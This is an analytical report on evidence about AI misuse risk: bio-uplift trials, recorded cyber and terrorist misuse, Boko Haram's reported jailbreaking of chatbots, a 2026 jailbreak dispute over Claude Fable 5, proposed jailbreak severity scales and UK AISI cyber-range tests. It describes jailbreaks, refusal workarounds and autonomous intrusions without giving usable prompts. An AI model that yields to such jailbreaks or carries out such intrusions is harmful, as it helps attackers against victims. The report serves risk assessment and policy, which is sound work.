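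The surprise did not change the forecasters' views of the danger much. Parry and colleagues had also asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged, and nine raised it. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the study in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. With this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

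They expected slow progress, with novices who used models reaching a median success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. It is unknown whether laboratory results will follow, and the review from September 2026 still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

### Are novices the right people to test?

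All these laboratory participants were beginners. Some biosecurity researchers think that people with partial training are a greater concern, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. Such a person already knows the basic techniques and would need a model to fill only a few gaps. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, included trained scientists, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

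The reply is that there are far more novices, so a small gain spread over many attempts could matter more than a large gain for a few, even if each novice is unlikely to succeed. The following numbers are invented.

| Group | Attempts a year | Chance of success without a model | With a model | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, small uplift | 100 | 0.01% | 0.014% | 0.004 |
| People with some training | 1 | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
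| Novices, large uplift | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 |

With the small uplift, novices add one success every 250 years, and the single trained person adds one every 20 years. If models become good enough to raise a novice's chance of success from almost zero to 1%, novices become by far the larger danger. So both sides can be right at different times. Trained people are likely to benefit first, and a regulator who waits for a trial to show large uplift among novices may learn of the danger late.

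The evidence that training increases uplift is suggestive at best. OpenAI's experts gained more from GPT-4 than its students did, but the experts also had a version that did not refuse. Hong and colleagues argue that trained researchers can judge a model's suggestions in ways novices can't, and cite demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained scientists' work. In their own trial, however, people with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from models when growing cells. That comparison covers only one task, and everyone in it was nearly a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

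No published trial appears to have tested trained people in a laboratory with and without a model. Righetti explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for original research than for established methods, and that dangerous work needs stricter oversight. He wants researchers to begin pilot studies now. Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do, which makes two small groups hard to compare. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices. Cost should not rule out a trial with experts, since the whole Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

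For now, developers have to judge the danger from trained users without such evidence. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It assumed that Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, could help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

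Anthropic also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this rating depended mostly on tests in which people questioned the model and judged that it fell short of expert-level ideas, strategic judgment and reliable technical guidance. The tests are relevant because a trained team would want these qualities from a specialist. But the results depend on how well the testers question the model, and a team that worked with it in a laboratory for months might get more out of it.

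## Recorded misuse and the risk of rare, severe harm

Trials are artificial, so some critics of regulation prefer to look at what people have actually done with AI models. Users have jailbroken chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the critics argue that if this had given them anything really dangerous, somebody would have done something terrible with it by now. The misuse on record has mostly been fraud, propaganda and ordinary cybercrime, so these critics conclude that the warnings of 2023 were overstated.

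In 2025 Jonathan Hall, the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, said that the absence of attacks using generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as quoted by Nair, a journalist at LADbible. Hall knew of one case in which a chatbot had discussed an attack with the attacker, a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021. In his official report, however, he predicted that terrorists would exploit generative AI and considered seven kinds of harm that might follow.

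### The record in 2024

The critics' argument was strongest in 2024. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the propagandists the company had caught had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services. By October, the company had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes a sample of them, in which people used its models to debug malicious software, write articles and invent biographies for fake social media accounts. OpenAI saw no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating new malware or building viral audiences, and the deceptive activity that reached the most people was a hoax about the use of AI.

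Two of the cyber cases bear directly on uplift. A group suspected of working from China asked about known software flaws and wanted help with scripts. OpenAI judged that the models gave the group nothing it could not have found in public sources. A group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards mostly asked questions that an attacker would once have typed into a search engine. Both cases support the sceptics' claim about web search, with evidence from real attackers instead of volunteers. However, OpenAI was judging its own products, and it could not observe the same groups working without them.

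Much of this misuse probably needed no jailbreak, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. The record of 2024 therefore gives fairly little evidence about jailbreaks in particular.

### Later cases

Propaganda has changed least since then. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, about data centres and American tariffs. Neither drew much engagement from real people.

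Cybercrime has changed more. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. Claude carried out much of the intrusion by itself, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins.

The largest body of data comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but it knew enough about these to classify their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises the study, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the details.

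The main finding is that attackers had begun to use Claude in later and more complex stages of an attack. Its use for finding valid accounts inside an already breached network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic also scored each account for risk, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Attackers' methods changed less than the rise in their risk ratings suggests. Guru and colleagues found that attackers mainly used Claude to prepare attacks throughout the year, and that the median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves. About 67% used it to write malware, and only 6.5%, or 54 accounts, used it to move deeper into a network. Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and Claude grades one component of it. The share of accounts above a cut-off can also jump after small increases if many scores start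 just below it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Counting the techniques an attacker uses can also make the attacker look less dangerous than they are. The group behind the November 2025 campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

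Skill made little difference to the number of techniques attackers used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. According to Guru and colleagues, using 16 might have indicated a well-resourced team five years earlier. This suggests that AI now helps beginners do some of what used to take expertise, but the study has no baseline, such as the same people using existing hacking tools.

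Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic concluded that individuals could now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes several of the cases. Two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates attacked about fifty organisations. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile software, but the group's test rocket appears to have failed. Anthropic also reported five cases in which working scientists did biological research that could have supported weapons development, though it did not assert that they intended harm.

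As of 2024, recorded misuse of AI models was mostly fraud, propaganda and ordinary cybercrime. The record now also includes largely automated espionage, mass surveillance and weapons software, but still no mass-casualty attack that depended on a model. The Next Web summarises the cyber cases as cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack, which is somewhat reassuring, provided that attacks do not also become more frequent.

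### Boko Haram's reported use of chatbots

The most serious reported case of people using jailbroken models for violence comes from Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, published a study of how the jihadist group Boko Haram used AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions.

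Sources told Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, that foreign operatives, some of them linked to Islamic State, had trained selected commanders to use chatbots and get past their refusals. At one session, dozens of members watched a demonstration on a big screen. Both Boko Haram factions set up special units to question the models, pass the answers to commanders, and manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Members wanted help with weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks. When a model refused, they worked around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

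If the accounts are accurate, the safeguards of the time did not stop an organised group that kept trying. The accounts are more credible because members of rival factions told Juelich similar things. A group that pays for subscriptions and staffs a unit presumably finds the answers useful.

The study is much weaker evidence of uplift. Juelich did not measure how much the models helped or claim that they made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But even without AI, the group had human expertise to draw on, from its experienced commanders and perhaps from the visitors who taught it to use chatbots. Some of the help also involved requests that no safeguard would block. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former fighter says that the group used AI to learn how to jump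 trenches on motorcycles.

Nearly all the accounts concern 2023 and 2024, and only one interviewee could describe use as late as 2025, so the study can't show whether later safeguards would fail. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites the study as a reason for urgency and notes that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. That willingness could lead to more attempts, but the uses the former members described were all conventional.

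Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, keeps a wider count. His tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). It is unclear whether those people would have died without the AI's help. Still, Hall had known of only one case a year earlier, though part of the difference is probably older cases that had not yet come to light.

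### Why a quiet record is weak evidence about catastrophe

Developers detect only some of the misuse of their models. According to former members, Boko Haram had been using chatbots since 2023 when Hall wrote that the issue might be overblown. None of the cases in OpenAI's October 2024 report involved the group. OpenAI learned of both cyber groups described above from tip-offs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation, so one company may see only a part that looks innocent. No outsider can monitor a model that runs on the user's own computers. The surveillance system in Mali used such models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

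Partial detection matters less for catastrophes that actually happen. Everyone would notice a pandemic, even if investigators took a long time to connect it with an AI model. Attempts and near misses would give warning of a catastrophe, but they are much easier to overlook.

Developers also choose which cases to publish, which can distort the record in either direction. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. A reader who took them as typical would overestimate the danger, and even these cases did not include a catastrophe. But companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to publish damaging cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and biological agents in its biology cases, which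 was sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious those cases were.

The record also lags behind the models. Juelich published her findings in 2026, but they mostly concern the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities to train a rival. Anthropic says that the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. That may be why, but the models were also newer, so people had less time to misuse them and Anthropic had less time to notice. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the misuse of weaker models is a poor guide to the harm it could do if misused.

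### The rule of three

Even a complete and current record would reveal little about events that happen very rarely. Suppose that severe events occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is:

*P(no events) = e^(−λT)*

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians set this probability to 5%. Then λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

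*highest compatible rate, at 95% confidence = 3 ÷ T*

Under the rule of three, if there have been no events in three years, the true rate could still be as high as about one a year.

| True rate of severe events | Chance of seeing none in three years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One every 2 years | 22% |
| One every 10 years | 74% |
| One every 100 years | 97% |

Even if AI-enabled catastrophes happened once every ten years on average, an appalling rate, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing none in the first three years. It would take 300 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper limit on the rate to one a century by observation alone.

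One a year is only an upper limit, and quoting it as a forecast would be dishonest. Such a rate is very unlikely, because mass-casualty biological attacks were rare before chatbots existed and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not find that they helped more novices complete the core tasks. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but if models are becoming more capable, the rate in the fourth year may be higher than the average over the first three.

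Most estimates are far below one event a year, and at such low rates a record with no events barely helps to choose between them. Righetti estimates a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, rising to 1% with a capable future AI system. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.6% at the lower rate and 97.0% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after three years without one, give the lower rate a probability of 50.6%.

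The rule also works for attempts, and here it gives the critics some support. When people attempt a harm often, the record soon becomes large enough to learn from. By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted just over 20 operations and seen no breakthrough. If those operations were representative, at most about 15% (3/20) of such operations would achieve one.

### What would change each side's mind

Years without a mass-casualty attack that depends on AI should greatly lower confidence in people who predicted imminent disaster, but barely lower confidence in those who warned of a small yearly risk. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster put the yearly chance of such an attack at 50%, another put it at 1%, and an onlooker thought each equally likely to be right. After three years without an attack, the onlooker should give the first forecaster only about an 11% chance of being right. If the first forecaster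 had said 2%, that chance would have fallen only from 50% to 49%.

Anderljung and colleagues avoid this penalty because they gave no probability and conceded that existing models did not yet appear dangerous. But without a probability or a date, their warning is hard to test. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes a related complaint that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculative worst cases instead of demonstrated use. It predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which describes fairly well what former Boko Haram members reported.

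People who attribute every year with little reported misuse to poor detection, but count every reported case as confirmation of the risk, are not basing their belief on evidence, because no record could count against it. Critics make a similar mistake if they dismiss each new case because it was only conventional, only digital or only an attempt.

Attempts are better evidence of the risk than catastrophes because there should be many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious attempt in 100 succeeds and that developers detect one attempt in ten. If there were one catastrophe a year, there would be about 100 attempts a year, and developers would detect about 30 in three years. Finding none would be strong evidence against that rate. But if there were one catastrophe a century, they would detect only about 0.3 attempts in three years on average, so finding none would be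 unsurprising. Anthropic has not reported anyone clearly trying to build a biological weapon, which is therefore some evidence against the most alarming estimates. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check how much the company's monitoring misses.

Supporters of checks before release should lower their estimates of the risk of severe harm if open-weight models that score high on tests of dangerous capability circulate for several years and police and health agencies see no increase in serious attempts to cause such harm. Safeguards could not explain that result, since users can remove them from these models. Supporters should also lower their estimates if independent investigators search developers' logs thoroughly and find that hardly anyone is trying to use the models for such harm.

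Critics should raise their estimates of the risk if a criminal case produces chat logs of a model helping an attacker complete a step he had already failed at. Such logs would show what he could do with and without the model, a comparison the Boko Haram interviews lack. A sustained rise in successful cyberattacks reported by victims should also worry critics more than a rise in Anthropic's risk scores, because better detection of banned accounts could not explain a rise in victims' reports.

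## Cyber capability and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether a jailbreak had made a model dangerous. The government had learned that researchers could get past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, and ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic replied that the bypass gave nobody an ability they didn't already have. Anthropic was now making, about its own product, an objection that critics of regulation had raised since 2023.

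Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic split the release because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Shortly before the release, Anthropic's researchers had warned that one person with no special expertise could now turn a month of published software fixes into working attacks in an afternoon, the security news site The Hacker News reported.

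### The order of 12 June

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the release. It relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, this was the first government order to use export controls to restrict an AI model.

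Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X. The Hacker News quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

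The partner was apparently Amazon. The Information, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's research had helped prompt the order, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to the *Journal*, Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get information from Fable that could help with cyberattacks and that it should have withheld. Amazon competes with Anthropic to some extent because it develops its own models, but it also offers Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, so its concern is hard to dismiss as an attack on a rival.

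Two days after the order, Semafor reported a different motive, the government's fear that a group linked to China had gained access. It was unclear who the group was, how it had got in, or how the government knew. If the report is right, it would explain some odd features of the order. A jailbreak works equally well for an American, so barring foreigners is a strange response to one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to jailbreak safeguards that Anthropic had already relaxed for them. However, the government may have used export controls simply because they were the quickest legal tool available.

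The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because the government trusted a list of vetted customers more than a model's refusals. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

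### Anthropic's defence

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. In its statement of 12 June, the company called the bypass a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, previously known flaws. The company wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

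The fuller account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to eight other models: five of its own earlier ones, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far weaker than Fable. Several of the others could also find all the flaws in Amazon's report.

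This is the comparison that critics of regulation had been asking for, and it suggests that the bypass added little or nothing. The choice of baseline hardly matters either. GPT-5.5 is a demanding baseline. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. But Haiku 4.5, a much less demanding baseline, also passed.

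Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed in the comparison, or whether its testers told the models where to look. A model that finds a flaw unaided on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs ten tries and a hint. The test also covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable, and others might have got more with the same technique.

Some outside scrutiny supports Anthropic's account. Amazon took part in the two-week review, so it would have been awkward for Anthropic to misrepresent Amazon's findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the incident. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's paraphrase of their view.

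Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway, by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended the standoff. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If the bypass really added nothing, those interruptions bring honest users no direct security benefit, though the fix did get the model back online.

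### What a wider bypass would have reached

Anthropic's defence is strong because it is based on what the model actually produced, but the government could reasonably consider the capabilities that the safeguards still blocked. Anthropic itself thought the underlying model too dangerous to offer to the public without heavy safeguards, and within days of the release somebody had bypassed part of them. A partial bypass exposes little dangerous capability in a model like Haiku 4.5, but with Fable the question was whether it could be extended.

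After the relaunch, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity request, which help clarify what the safeguards were meant to block. Most security work is dual use, meaning that it can help attackers or defenders, and the categories reflect which side gains more.

| Category | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
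| High-risk dual use | Authorised practice attacks, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The safety margin consists of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. It sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor.

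That label fits the search for known flaws better than it fits the exploit demonstration. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Defenders do write such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, and Anthropic describes everything in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. Still, a model that was supposed to withhold exploits produced one. The bypass probably broke a limit Anthropic had set, even though what it unlocked was freely available elsewhere.

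Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable by the time it returned. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch. But experts had got further than Amazon's report suggests. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable, says the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so its account may be consistent with Anthropic's. The extended jailbreak is more worrying than one that yields a single answer, because a real intrusion takes many steps.

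The more often people find narrow bypasses in models whose safeguards are otherwise sound, the less a narrow bypass should raise anyone's estimate that a universal one is within reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the launch an official thinks there is a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards are weak enough for someone to find a universal jailbreak within a month. Suppose also that if they are that weak, there is a 95% chance that someone will find a narrow bypass in the first few days.

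| Chance of an early narrow bypass if the safeguards are sound | Chance that they are weak, once someone finds a narrow bypass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 35% |
| 70% | 13% |

Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which would put Fable in the lower row. In that row, the news should have raised the official's estimate only from 10% to 13%. Someone who believed Anthropic's description of its safeguards as the best ever deployed might have expected them to last longer than a few days, and would be nearer the upper row.

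Even 10% might be too much for a model with Mythos-level skills. If so, the risk was already too high on 9 June, before anybody at Amazon had reported anything, and the time to object was before the release. The bypass gave officials a reason to look at the model again but, on the published evidence, little reason to think it had become much more dangerous since 9 June.

Anthropic also warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is true of a rule covering all models, but a rule could instead cover only those whose developers consider them unsafe without safeguards. In June 2026, such a rule would have exempted most of the market but not Fable. Anthropic's point that nobody knows how to prevent narrow jailbreaks would still apply to the few models the rule covered.

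### Two ways of grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and CNAS have each proposed one.

Anthropic's is the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

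- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort the good answers from the bad.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
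- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets none.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. People can then raise it, for example because Anthropic has no quick fix or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, as with Log4Shell today, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 however broad, easy and well known it is.

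The rule turns the critics' main objection into a procedure. In the product formula for risk, a zero for any factor makes the total zero. The draft applies this property only to capability. It makes sense not to extend it to discoverability, because a secret technique may later leak. When capability is above zero, the draft adds the factors instead of multiplying them, so a jailbreak that is broad, easy and public can make up some of the points it loses for a small capability gain. This seems sensible as a precaution.

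By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon bypass would get CJS-0. The company drew up a scale on which the jailbreak that had just lost it nearly three weeks of business would not count, though Amazon's part in the drafting is some reassurance. The Fable case also exposes a weakness in the rule. An assessor can measure only the gain that somebody has already demonstrated. If the person who finds a powerful technique tries it only on an easy target, other models will match the result, and a strict reading of the rule would end the inquiry there. Before giving a zero, an assessor should try the technique on the hardest tasks the model can do.

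Another weakness of capability gain is that it mainly measures whether the output helps experts and gives less weight to help for novices. Yet in Anthropic's own study of banned accounts, the least skilled attackers used nearly as many techniques as the most skilled. A jailbreak that brought many beginners up to the level of an ordinary professional could be very harmful even if it taught professionals nothing.

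CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It also has four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's but don't match them exactly.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does it add to abilities people already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations and autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
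| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The unlocks axis includes the critics' condition, as capability gain does, but CNAS proposes no rule that ends the assessment at a score of zero. CNAS's most useful addition is depth, because a jailbreak that holds for hours of autonomous work can let the model do nearly everything, whereas one that yields a single forbidden answer leaves the rest to the attacker. Depth would have distinguished Amazon's technique from the British institute's more clearly than any axis in Anthropic's draft.

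The proposals differ more over who does the grading. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, and try them on other companies' models. In June Anthropic ran this last check itself, for a jailbreak of its own product, and chose which other models to test. The same result from a government laboratory would have been more convincing. Under the CNAS proposal, the government would then choose a response based on the jailbreak's severity, such as a patch, identity checks on users, or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

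Neither proposal settles what should happen during the grading. The review of Amazon's report took two weeks, and Sacks's complaint was about what Anthropic did before that review began. Under its draft plans, Anthropic would start emergency measures for the worst jailbreaks only after confirming their severity, so the model would stay available in the meantime. The June order took the model away before the severity was confirmed. Some temporary restriction is easy to defend for a model known to be dangerous without its safeguards, but it could be much narrower than a worldwide shutdown. For instance, Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity questions to an older model for two weeks, as it already does with requests that its classifiers block.

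### The British test of December 2026

The Amazon report showed very little about what a leading model can do without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this directly by switching off a model's cyber safeguards and testing it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks.

In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network was weakly defended, and the institute had planted a way in.

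The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend, and nobody deliberately built an attack path into it. The models' only instruction was to take administrative control of the part of the network that held the research.

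AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs, and AISI published the median times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
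| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

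At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in all twelve of its runs could have a true success rate as low as 78%, and one that succeeds in all eleven could have a rate as low as 76%. Both figures are far above GPT-5.6 Sol's record. But all these runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that the models can reliably beat that network and are weaker evidence of how many others they could beat. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score also excludes any runs that did not finish.

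The conditions of the test matter a great deal, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists most of them. Several made the task easier than a real attack:

- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One built-in Windows protection was off, because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
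- The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and had no real users. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services, so success there may not carry over to a typical business. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

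The absence of defenders is probably the biggest qualification. A model that spends 15 hours experimenting inside a network will cause some unusual activity, which a good security team might notice. However, many organisations have no such team on duty overnight, and at $168 an attempt, an attacker who is caught can afford to try again elsewhere.

Other tests also show that Astra was a large step up. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular used real software and hardware with unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

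### Is the condition now met for cyberattacks?

There is good evidence that the strongest models of late 2026, with their safeguards off, give people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, which is what the critics' condition requires.

AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure uplift, but this matters less for hacking than for biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. The model carried out the whole simulated intrusion from a single instruction, so a person with access to it would have needed to supply only a target, some money and the intent to do harm. A web search provides far less help than that, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been offering shortly before, failed every time. The gain is therefore large even compared with a recent model.

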